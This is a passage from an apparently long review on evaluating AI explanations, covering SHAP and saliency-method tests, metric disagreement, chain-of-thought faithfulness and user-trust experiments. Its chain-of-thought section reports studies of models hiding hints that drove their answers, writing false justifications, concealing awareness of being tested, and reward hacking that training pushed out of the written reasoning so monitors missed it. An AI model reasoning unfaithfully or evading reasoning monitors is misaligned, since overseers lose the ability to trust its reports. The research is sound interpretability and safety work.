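| 0.8 is added only if both features are present | 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 |
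| Each feature adds 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 is added if at least one feature is present | 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 |

The Shapley values are correct in all three rows. They divide the 0.8 among the features without counting any of it twice, whereas crediting each feature with 0.8 in the first model would double-count it. They do not show what would happen if the applicant moved house.

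Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure in which researchers at Wells Fargo use Shapley values to choose the reasons given in a credit refusal letter. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, though neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a letter with room for two reasons would mention late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the credit-use figure were an error, the applicant would not learn from the letter that it was worth checking.

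### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this problem extends far beyond a few awkward formulas. Its results cover attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

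A model with one feature shows the problem with completeness. Suppose an applicant with no income scores 0.1 and an applicant with £30,000 scores 0.5. Completeness requires income to receive an attribution of 0.4, measured from a baseline of zero income. The score might rise steadily all the way to £30,000, or it might peak at £25,000 and then fall. A small pay rise would increase the score of the applicant with £30,000 in the first case and reduce it in the second, but the attribution is 0.4 in both.

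The main theorem has two assumptions. The first is that features can vary continuously around the applicant's values and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy the second assumption. The yes-or-no features in the credit model do not satisfy the first, so the table of three models only illustrates the idea.

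Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution value, some model has both. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the attribution alone whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score. The rule has one guaranteed success rate across all models where raising the feature raises the score, and another across all models where it lowers the score. These two rates add up to at most 100%, a total that a coin toss also achieves, with 50% for each kind of model.

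The theorem describes the worst case, and real training might rarely produce the problematic models. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even in one very simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then moved single features up and down by as much as 10% of their range to check whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which measure a model's sensitivity to tiny changes, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The networks were small by present standards, though the theorem gives no reason to expect larger ones to be easier to explain.

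Despite the theorems, attributions work for linear models, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Users can also test the model directly by changing the feature and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a ten-feature model whose output changes no faster than its inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 trials would detect, without false alarms, over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change to the features moves the output by more than 1%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach soon becomes impractical without further knowledge of the model.

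SHAP can still be accurate about the quantity it defines, but it is a mistake to use that quantity to answer a different question, such as an applicant's "would a higher income help me?"

### Randomising the model

Another group of tests changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized over 95% of the labels. A heatmap that stays the same in either test cannot explain what the original network learned.

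Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test of randomizing the network's weights. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same heatmaps after randomization, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector. People find them convincing because they expect a bird-recognition network to rely on the outline of a bird.

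Whether Integrated Gradients passes the test depends on whether the tester considers the signs of its scores. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible in the method's output, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was unrelated to the original.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome also depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a faithful heatmap and an edge detector may both highlight it. The study therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to recognize only one. With these pictures, Guided Backpropagation and plain backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object and passed. Guided Backpropagation's earlier failure is still a good reason not to use its heatmaps as evidence about a network when the picture has a single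 object, but it does not prove that the method always ignores the model.

Passing the test with random weights is weak evidence that a method is faithful. A method could calculate the credit model's weights correctly and then swap the names of income and postcode. Its output would change whenever the weights did, so it would pass the test but give applicants the wrong reason every time.

### Models with known answers

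The swapped names would be obvious to a tester who already knows how the model works. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, each performing one known operation, such as a weighted sum or a logical "and". They also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a particular trigger word appears. A faithful method should attribute that response to the trigger word. The table gives some of their results. LIME's scores for the first three tests come from its plain linear version.

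| Method | Weighted sum (error) | Features that cancel each other (error) | Logical "and" (error) | Trigger word (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.669 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.355 | 0.135 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.367 |

Every method in the table is perfect on the weighted sum, but none is best on every test. Integrated Gradients is exact on "and" but came last of the five methods tested on the trigger word. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because it relies on intermediate steps between a baseline and the input, and no such steps exist between two words. Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, so the large gap between their results probably reflects the quality of the estimates. A developer therefore can't judge a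 method's accuracy from the name "SHAP" alone.

The tests also revealed a discrepancy in how DeepLIFT was programmed. DeepLIFT compares a network's internal signals with those for a baseline input, and it should ignore features that have no effect on the model's prediction. But the version in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied one step of the calculation at a different point than the method's inventors recommend. After they corrected this, the error was zero.

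This finding is convincing because a feature with no effect should get no credit under any theory of explanation. The right answer for "and" is less certain. Lee and colleagues set most of their correct attributions by replacing features with a baseline value, usually 0. As the second credit formula shows, there is no neutral way to decide whether two features that work only together should get 0.4 each or 0.8 each. A benchmark has to use some convention, and methods that share it will score better.

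Success on a hand-built network may also not carry over to a trained one. In another test, Lee and colleagues trained networks to recognize shapes on patterned backgrounds that gave no clue to the shape. About 95% of the attribution fell on the shape for one type of network, and about 70% for another type, a vision transformer. Because the networks were trained rather than built by hand, nobody knew whether the methods were less accurate on the transformer or the transformer really used the background.

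### When methods disagree, and when metrics do

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines several measures of this disagreement and uses them to compare pairs of methods on datasets that include COMPAS, a collection of criminal records used to predict reoffending. Feature agreement is the proportion of top features that two explanations share. Rank agreement also requires the shared features to have the same rank, and sign agreement requires them to push the output in the same direction. For example, if income is the only feature in the top two of both explanations, their feature agreement is 50%. If income is first in one and second in the other, their rank agreement is zero.

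Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. For the second credit formula, a deletion method would give postcode 0.8 and SHAP would give it 0.4, and both values are correct for what each method measures. But when methods disagree, a developer who can choose freely among them can also choose the explanation that looks best.

The metrics that should settle such disputes also give conflicting results. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics on photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (objects represented as sets of points in space). They examined 7,560 combinations of method, metric, model and dataset. For each method, they checked whether metrics meant to measure the same quality, such as faithfulness, ranked it more consistently than expected by chance. On photographs, this was true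 in only about 27% of cases for four of the methods, including DeepLIFT. For Kernel SHAP and two other methods, it was true in a large majority of cases.

LRP Attention, a method for transformer networks, ranked first of the 17 methods on three of the eleven faithfulness metrics for images and last on another. A researcher could therefore promote or dismiss it by choosing a suitable metric. Most of the metrics, however, ranked Kernel SHAP among the least faithful methods on images.

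A method's rank also depended on the type of data. LIME ranked last on five of the faithfulness metrics for images but first on three for point clouds. Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, as a starting point because it ranked consistently well for faithfulness and robustness. No method ranked high on every quality and type of data. The rankings only compare the 17 methods with each other, so the best one could still be unfaithful.

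More recent work has not resolved the conflict. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents containing both text and images, compared how its faithfulness metrics rank explanation methods. Two of the metrics did not correlate with any of the others and could not reliably tell the methods apart. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier study by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly and that some depend heavily on settings their inventors had not documented.

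Researchers can test a metric by using it to score explanations known to be worthless. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) did this with random heatmaps, the output of an edge detector and a fixed mathematical pattern. No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three near the bottom across the models and datasets. Therefore, if a real explanation scores no better than a random one, a developer cannot tell whether the explanation is unfaithful or the metric is unreliable.

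Using several metrics reduces the risk of relying on a bad one. It does not justify averaging their scores, because a high average could hide a complete failure on the one property that matters for the task. Deletion metrics can also share a weakness, such as using unfamiliar inputs, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent metrics.

### What the tests can establish without a known answer

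People who need an explanation rarely know the model well enough to judge it as a whole, but they can test narrower claims. For example, anyone with access to the model can quickly check whether changing a particular applicant's postcode lowers the score by 0.6. The general claim that an explanation is faithful is too vague for any of the tests in this section to confirm.

Tests are also useful for ruling out explanations. If changing debt never affects the credit score, an explanation that presents debt as a cause is wrong. If a heatmap stays the same after the network's weights are randomized, it is not evidence of what the network learned. Neither conclusion requires a correct explanation for comparison. A good score on a deletion test shows only that the explanation predicted the model's response to those deletions from that baseline.

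The bank should therefore choose the baseline to suit the question. Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing a refused applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, because the applicant wants to know what was missing. Using an applicant with perfect values on everything instead could draw attention to differences that had little to do with the refusal.

With three yes-or-no features, there are only eight possible combinations, so the bank could list all eight scores and check every claim against the list. Thirty features would allow more than a billion, so the bank would have to test a sample. It would learn most by testing changes that applicants could make and errors that could plausibly occur in their records.

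## Whether language models' written explanations are faithful

A bank could have a language model read loan applications and explain its decisions in prose. Prose has no scores to rank, so most tests for feature attributions do not apply to it directly. Instead, researchers often add something to the input that changes the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it.

### Reasoning before the answer, justification after it

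A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each depends on all the text before it. If the model writes "good income, low debt, so approve", it computes "approve" from input that includes the reasons, so they may affect the decision. Researchers call reasoning written before an answer a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to write long ones. If the model writes "approve" first and then gives its reasons, the reasons cannot affect the decision. They can be accurate only if the model can describe the computation that produced "approve".

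Language models often cannot accurately explain in writing how they reached an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. The network partly relied on a stored pattern for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60". When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school.

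Reasoning written before the answer can also leave out part of the computation. Barez and colleagues cite cases in which a model wrongly gave the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct length of 13 a few lines later. The model did not mention the change, so it must have made the correction outside the written reasoning.

### Why fluent text is plausible by default

Language models learn from human writing, in which people usually give sensible reasons for their conclusions. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning to what a tutor might say to a student. Unfaithful prose rarely looks strange, whereas an unfaithful heatmap may. A language model that judged applicants by postcode could easily give income and debt as its reasons, because people who write about loans usually discuss them. The bank would then get explanation A, even though nobody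 had designed it to please loan officers.

Written reasoning can mislead other models too. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of another's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many records the comparison covered or why the checker did worse with the reasoning. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped checkers find problems.

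Prose explanations are also hard to test automatically, which may be why Dembinsky and colleagues found only two groups of metrics already in use for them. An attribution of 0.6 to postcode gives a tester a feature to change and a number to compare with the result. A sentence such as "The applicant's circumstances suggest stability" specifies no feature or number, so a person or another language model must first interpret it, and may misinterpret it.

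### The hint test

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the hint.

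The test lets the researcher identify one real cause of the answer without understanding the network. Only the hint has changed, so if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the hint must have caused the switch.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 200 questions and a hint changes 60 of the answers. If the explanations for 15 of those 60 answers mention the hint, the rate is 15/60, or 25%, and the other 140 cases do not count. If the model's answers vary by chance, some of the 60 would have changed without the hint. For example, if repeating the questions without a hint moves 6 answers to the options that the hints favoured, the hints caused only about 54 of the changes, and the true rate could be as high as 15/54, or 28%.

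A model with a higher rate can still have more hidden influences. If a second model switches its answer on only 10 questions and mentions the hint in 2, its rate is 20% and it leaves the hint out 8 times, compared with 45 times for the first model. A bank would want to know both how often an improper factor changes decisions and how often the explanation mentions it. It could measure both by changing the postcode on real applications instead of planting a hint.

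### How often models mention the hint

The test comes from Turpin and colleagues (2023), whose experiments Barez and colleagues summarize. In one experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks.

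Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. According to Exame, the models often wrote false justifications for these answers.

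In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, including DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the hinted runs.

| Study | Model | Used hints that the text mentioned |
|---|---|---|
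| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, cited by Barez and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans, cited by Barez and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, not a reasoning model | 7% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

The table gives two very different rates for DeepSeek-R1, so the rate depends on the test as much as on the model. It also varies greatly with the kind of hint. The models Young tested mentioned only 35.5% of the "consistency" hints they used, compared with 53.9% of those that appealed to the user's opinion. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Rates also depend on how researchers decide whether a text acknowledged the hint. In earlier work on the same 10,276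 cases, Young found that three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. That gap makes small differences between models meaningless, but it can't explain a range of 50 points.

The text that the software displays also affects what a user learns. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. This method can overcount, since a text may mention the professor without relying on the professor's opinion. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an applicant who saw only the final answer would probably miss most of the acknowledgements.

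Hint tests cover only influences that researchers have planted. Anthropic has also compared a model's text with its internal signals, using a tool that translates those signals into words. Infobae's *Una IA que aprendió a hacer trampa* (2026) reports that the tool found signs in 16% of behavioural tests and 26% of programming tests that Claude had recognized it was being tested, but Claude mentioned this in its own text less than 1% of the time. In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return a wrong result. The model worked out the correct answer internally and wrote that instead, without mentioning the discrepancy. The tool's translations are also written explanations of a network, so researchers have to test their faithfulness too.

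### What happens when training penalizes the words

A developer who finds a shortcut described in a model's written reasoning may want to train it away. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts, called "reward hacks", earn a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that works only on the examples in the test.

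According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while the solutions showed 26% more of the characteristics associated with hacking. The share of hacks that the reasoning left out rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase accurately reflects the number of hacks, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number of hacks not mentioned in the text rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

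In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The experiment was small and used a model that Google did not release, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. But Barez and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating.

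A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer using the shortcut or by leaving it out of the text. Leaving it out keeps the reward from the shortcut, so training can favour omitting the shortcut from the text over no longer using it.

The same could happen if a company trained a model to write explanations that people like. Suppose a bank's loan officers rate each explanation, and the bank uses their ratings as a reward. Explanations that cite postcode get low ratings, and those that cite income and debt get high ones. The model can then earn high ratings by citing income and debt while still deciding by postcode. Herman worried that researchers would gradually select persuasive explanation methods, but here training would select persuasive explanations automatically, perhaps over millions of examples. It would also remove explanations that might have revealed the model's reliance on postcode.

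Google says it avoids using the output of programs that monitor a model's reasoning as a training signal, so that the reasoning remains useful for finding problems. This policy may not be enough, because other companies have accidentally used models' reasoning in training. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of a model's chains of thought to the reward calculation, and that nobody noticed for a long time.

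A trainer might try to make a model's explanations more faithful by rewarding it for mentioning hints, which the trainer knows are real causes of its decisions. Zaman and Srivastava warn that the model could learn to mention hints without becoming any better at reporting the other factors behind those decisions.

### Whether written reasoning counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of recent papers that use chain of thought treat it as a way to interpret the model. They found this claim in 244 of the 1,000 papers they examined, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI. They argue that written reasoning is not enough to support this claim. A language model performs many computations in parallel, and a single line of argument can describe only some of them. The model may also be able to reach the same answer in several ways. If a researcher deletes the step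 "144 = 12 × 12" from the working for the square root of 144, the model still answers 12, so the answer did not depend on that step.

Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to reflect the decision process accurately and also to reason correctly, which includes following the law where it applies. An explanation that truthfully reported an unlawful reason for refusing a loan would therefore fail. That is the wrong result for an auditor, who most needs a truthful account when the model's reasoning is bad. Barez and colleagues' evidence that explanations omit causes does not depend on the requirement of correct reasoning.

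Zaman and Srivastava reply that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. An explanation that leaves out the hint may still describe other things that affected the answer. They tested three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed the hint test for every model, task and kind of hint. They then ran other tests on the explanations that failed. In one, they made the model "unlearn" a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the explanations they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

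They also generated 128 explanations per question, kept those whose answer switched to the hinted one, and estimated the chance that at least one explanation in batches of different sizes would mention the hint. With the professor hint and batches of 16, the largest size, the chance rose to nearly 90% for one model. They take this as a sign that many explanations omitted the hint for lack of space. This is weak evidence, because if each explanation independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A loan applicant gets only one explanation, which at that rate would omit the hint 87% of the time. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, larger batches made little difference.

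The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is still useful, but it does not help an applicant if the explanation omits the factor that decided the case. An applicant's postcode might prompt a model to write a long argument about irregular income, and that argument might contribute to the refusal. Every step of the argument would then have affected the decision, but the applicant would still not know about the postcode.

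Written reasoning is easier to defend as faithful when a model cannot solve the problem without it. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, cites research by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind that found written reasoning more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A model that must write down an intermediate result to use it later will probably get the answer wrong if it leaves that result out.

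Models also often fail to change their reasoning on request. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes experiments in which researchers told models, for example, to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. Most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, and they did worse on harder tasks. This may be changing, since Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control over its reasoning. Summarizing Google's report in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

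Barez and colleagues point out that some models also solve more problems when allowed to write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, particularly after special training. A model may therefore need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, but not the meaning of the words.

The defence also applies only to reasoning that the model has to write down. A model may need pages of working for a long calculation, but it needs none to follow a professor's hint or favour a postcode, so its explanation can omit these influences. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model solved a difficult problem than of whether an improper factor influenced a simple decision.

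## Experiments on how explanations affect people's trust and decisions

The methods described so far don't show what people will do with an explanation. A bank's loan officers may ignore a faithful explanation, or follow bad advice more readily because an unfaithful one sounded sensible. Researchers study these effects in experiments with people, and the results depend heavily on what they measure.

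### Four outcomes that can move apart

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* sorts user studies by whether they measure trust, understanding, usability or the joint performance of people and AI. These outcomes are easy to confuse.

- Liking is how clear or satisfying people say an explanation is.
- Reported trust is how far people say they would rely on the model.
- Prediction is how well people can tell in advance what the model will do, which researchers test by forward simulation.
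- Appropriate reliance means following the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

The bank can tell whether its decisions will improve only by measuring appropriate reliance. Suppose the model advises on 100 applications and is right about 70 of them. The invented figures below show how officers might respond.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
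| Right advice followed (out of 70) | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 30) | 12 | 20 |
| All advice followed | 72 | 84 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 74 |

With explanations, the officers follow the model more often and probably say they trust it more. But they accept eight more pieces of wrong advice and only four more pieces of right advice, so they make four more mistakes.

Explanations can also improve decisions merely by persuading people to follow advice more often. If they raised acceptance by 10 percentage points for right and wrong advice alike, the officers would follow right advice 7 more times and wrong advice 3 more times. They would get 82 decisions right instead of 78, but would be no better at telling right advice from wrong. This gain grows with the model's accuracy, so an experiment with a very accurate model can make an uninformative explanation look useful.

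### Empty explanations

An empty, or "placebic", explanation looks like a reason but gives no information, such as "We refused your application because your score was too low." Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested such explanations in a laboratory with 30 people, who used a nutrition recommender that gave no explanations, placebic ones or real ones. Participants reported similar trust with placebic and real explanations. With so few people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

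*Beyond Satisfaction (2025)* compares how satisfied people are with explanations and how well they perform. Participants studied examples with the correct decision to learn when to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. One group received no explanations, one received placebic explanations, and one received "actionable" explanations that they could apply to new cases. People found the placebic and actionable explanations equally satisfying, but the group with actionable explanations learned more.

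Most experiments compare a new explanation with no explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal (2025)* argues that this comparison is too easy, since almost any explanation will raise satisfaction unless it is obviously false. A placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but gives no useful information, is a better baseline because a real explanation can beat it only by being informative.

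*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow (2025)* cites a 60-person study by Nourani and colleagues in which meaningless explanations made it harder for users to judge how well a system performed.

### The explanation people prefer and the one that helps

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments that used the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI classified each meal by whether fat made up more than a given share of its nutrients, and it was wrong about a quarter of the time. Its explanations either showed four photographs of meals it identified as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognized.

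In the first experiment, 183 participants knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer, which is a form of forward simulation. They preferred the explanations that showed similar meals and trusted them more. In the second experiment, other participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. They preferred the lists of ingredients and trusted them more, but recognized the AI's mistakes better when they saw similar meals.

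A developer who relied on preferences in the second experiment would therefore have chosen the explanation that was worse at exposing errors. Preferences in the first experiment happened to favour the better explanation, but they did not predict what people would prefer when making real decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that forward simulation forces people to study the explanation, while people with a decision to make can skim or ignore it. People often avoid the effort of thinking, even when a lot is at stake.

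The photographs may have helped because participants could check them. In one example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the pictures could see the mistake. A list of ingredients can also reveal a mistake, but people can easily read it without looking back at the plate.

These results weaken the case for using forward simulation to test whether explanations are useful, although it remains a reasonable test of understanding. People who cannot predict a model's output after carefully studying its explanations are unlikely to understand the model when they are busy. However, someone who predicts the output correctly may still not use that knowledge at work.

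### Experiments that vary faithfulness

Few experiments directly test whether people trust faithful explanations more than unfaithful ones. Buçinca and colleagues describe one by Lakkaraju and Bastani that showed participants either truthful explanations that revealed a model's bias or misleading ones that did not. Trust in the same biased model was almost ten times higher with the misleading explanations. In the credit example, ranking explanations by trust would likewise put A above B, the faithful one.

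The effect could be smaller when an unfaithful explanation hides nothing discreditable. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies in which explanations increased trust even when they were incorrect, and two in which nonsensical or less faithful explanations could reduce it. These results are compatible if people lose trust only when an explanation looks wrong.

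In their own experiment, Baer and colleagues varied how faithful heatmaps were and measured how well people understood the AI. They showed 200 people a series of curves. A simulated AI classified each curve as A if one particular stretch contained a peak and as B if it contained a valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere hid the pattern, so participants needed a heatmap to find the relevant stretch. One group saw heatmaps in the right place. For the other three, the researchers shifted the heatmaps so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the correct stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

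| Overlap with the correct stretch | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | People who could state the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's predictions were clearly worse at 70% than at 100%, by 7 to 22 percentage points. The difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance. Predictions got almost no worse between 70% and 55%, since people were already close to guessing. A small improvement in a faithfulness score may therefore make no difference to users, either because the explanation was already good enough or because it is still too poor to help.

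Even a fully correct heatmap helped only some people. Of the 51 who saw it, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others did little better than chance. Only 12 of those 23 could state the rule. Some of the other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without being able to put the rule into words.

People's ratings did not reliably show how much they had learned. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with correct heatmaps. Ratings correlated with performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct, with correlations of only 0.28 to 0.43. User ratings are therefore least informative when an explanation is unfaithful, which is when developers most need a warning.

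Every group in this experiment had heatmaps, so the results don't show whether a bad heatmap is worse than none. The participants also had no prior beliefs about the curves, so no heatmap could look more plausible to them than another. Loan officers do have prior beliefs about loans, and an unfaithful explanation that matches those beliefs could do more harm than a misplaced heatmap.

Experiments have also found that incorrect explanations can harm people's decisions. In a study by Morrison and colleagues, described by Baer and colleagues, incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. In a study of architectural styles by Spitzer and colleagues, they also reduced people's accuracy afterwards, when people worked alone. Both studies used plainly wrong explanations, so they provide little evidence about the effects of subtle errors.

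Researchers who compare existing explanation methods have found weaker links. Colin and colleagues, also cited by Baer and colleagues, found no clear relation between heatmaps' faithfulness scores and people's ability to predict a model's behavior. But the heatmaps also differed in complexity and appearance, and the scores are unreliable. Either problem could have hidden a real relation.

### Right advice and wrong advice

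Many early experiments found that people decide better with an AI that gives explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%, so leaving people out would have given the most accurate decisions. As the example of the 100 applications showed, explanations can raise accuracy in such a setting just by making people follow the AI more often.

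Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant. 1,626 people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone in the comparison saw the AI's recommendation, and some also saw explanations, which were highlighted influential words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. Some explanations came from the AI and others from human experts.

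People and AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks. But explanations did not significantly improve results over showing only the AI's confidence in its answer. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

In a pilot study with 50 people in each of three conditions, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers made people less likely to accept wrong advice. When only the words supporting the AI's answer were highlighted, people may have stopped reading before they reached the evidence against it. But highlighting both sides did not raise overall accuracy, and an "adaptive" version that highlighted both sides only when the AI was unsure did not significantly improve it either.

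In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. When the model also gave its sources, people relied less on incorrect answers and more appropriately on correct ones. People were also less willing to accept an incorrect answer when its explanation was inconsistent.

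The explanations in this experiment gave details supporting an answer, but did not necessarily describe how the model reached it. Sources still helped, probably because people could check them. They would be little use if the links were broken or led to unreliable pages. The result for inconsistencies implies that if developers train a model to write smoother explanations without making it more accurate, people would have fewer signs that something is wrong.

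### What the studies show when combined

Individual experiments often have conflicting results, so researchers have pooled them in meta-analyses, which calculate an average effect and give more weight to more precise results. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined studies of explainability and trust. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compared people who had an AI's advice and explanations with people who had only the advice or no help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered human-AI teams with or without explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code newer experiments, all of which involved generative AI.

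The results below are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, except for the correlation with trust. The last column gives I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Comparison | Pooled result (95% interval) | I² |
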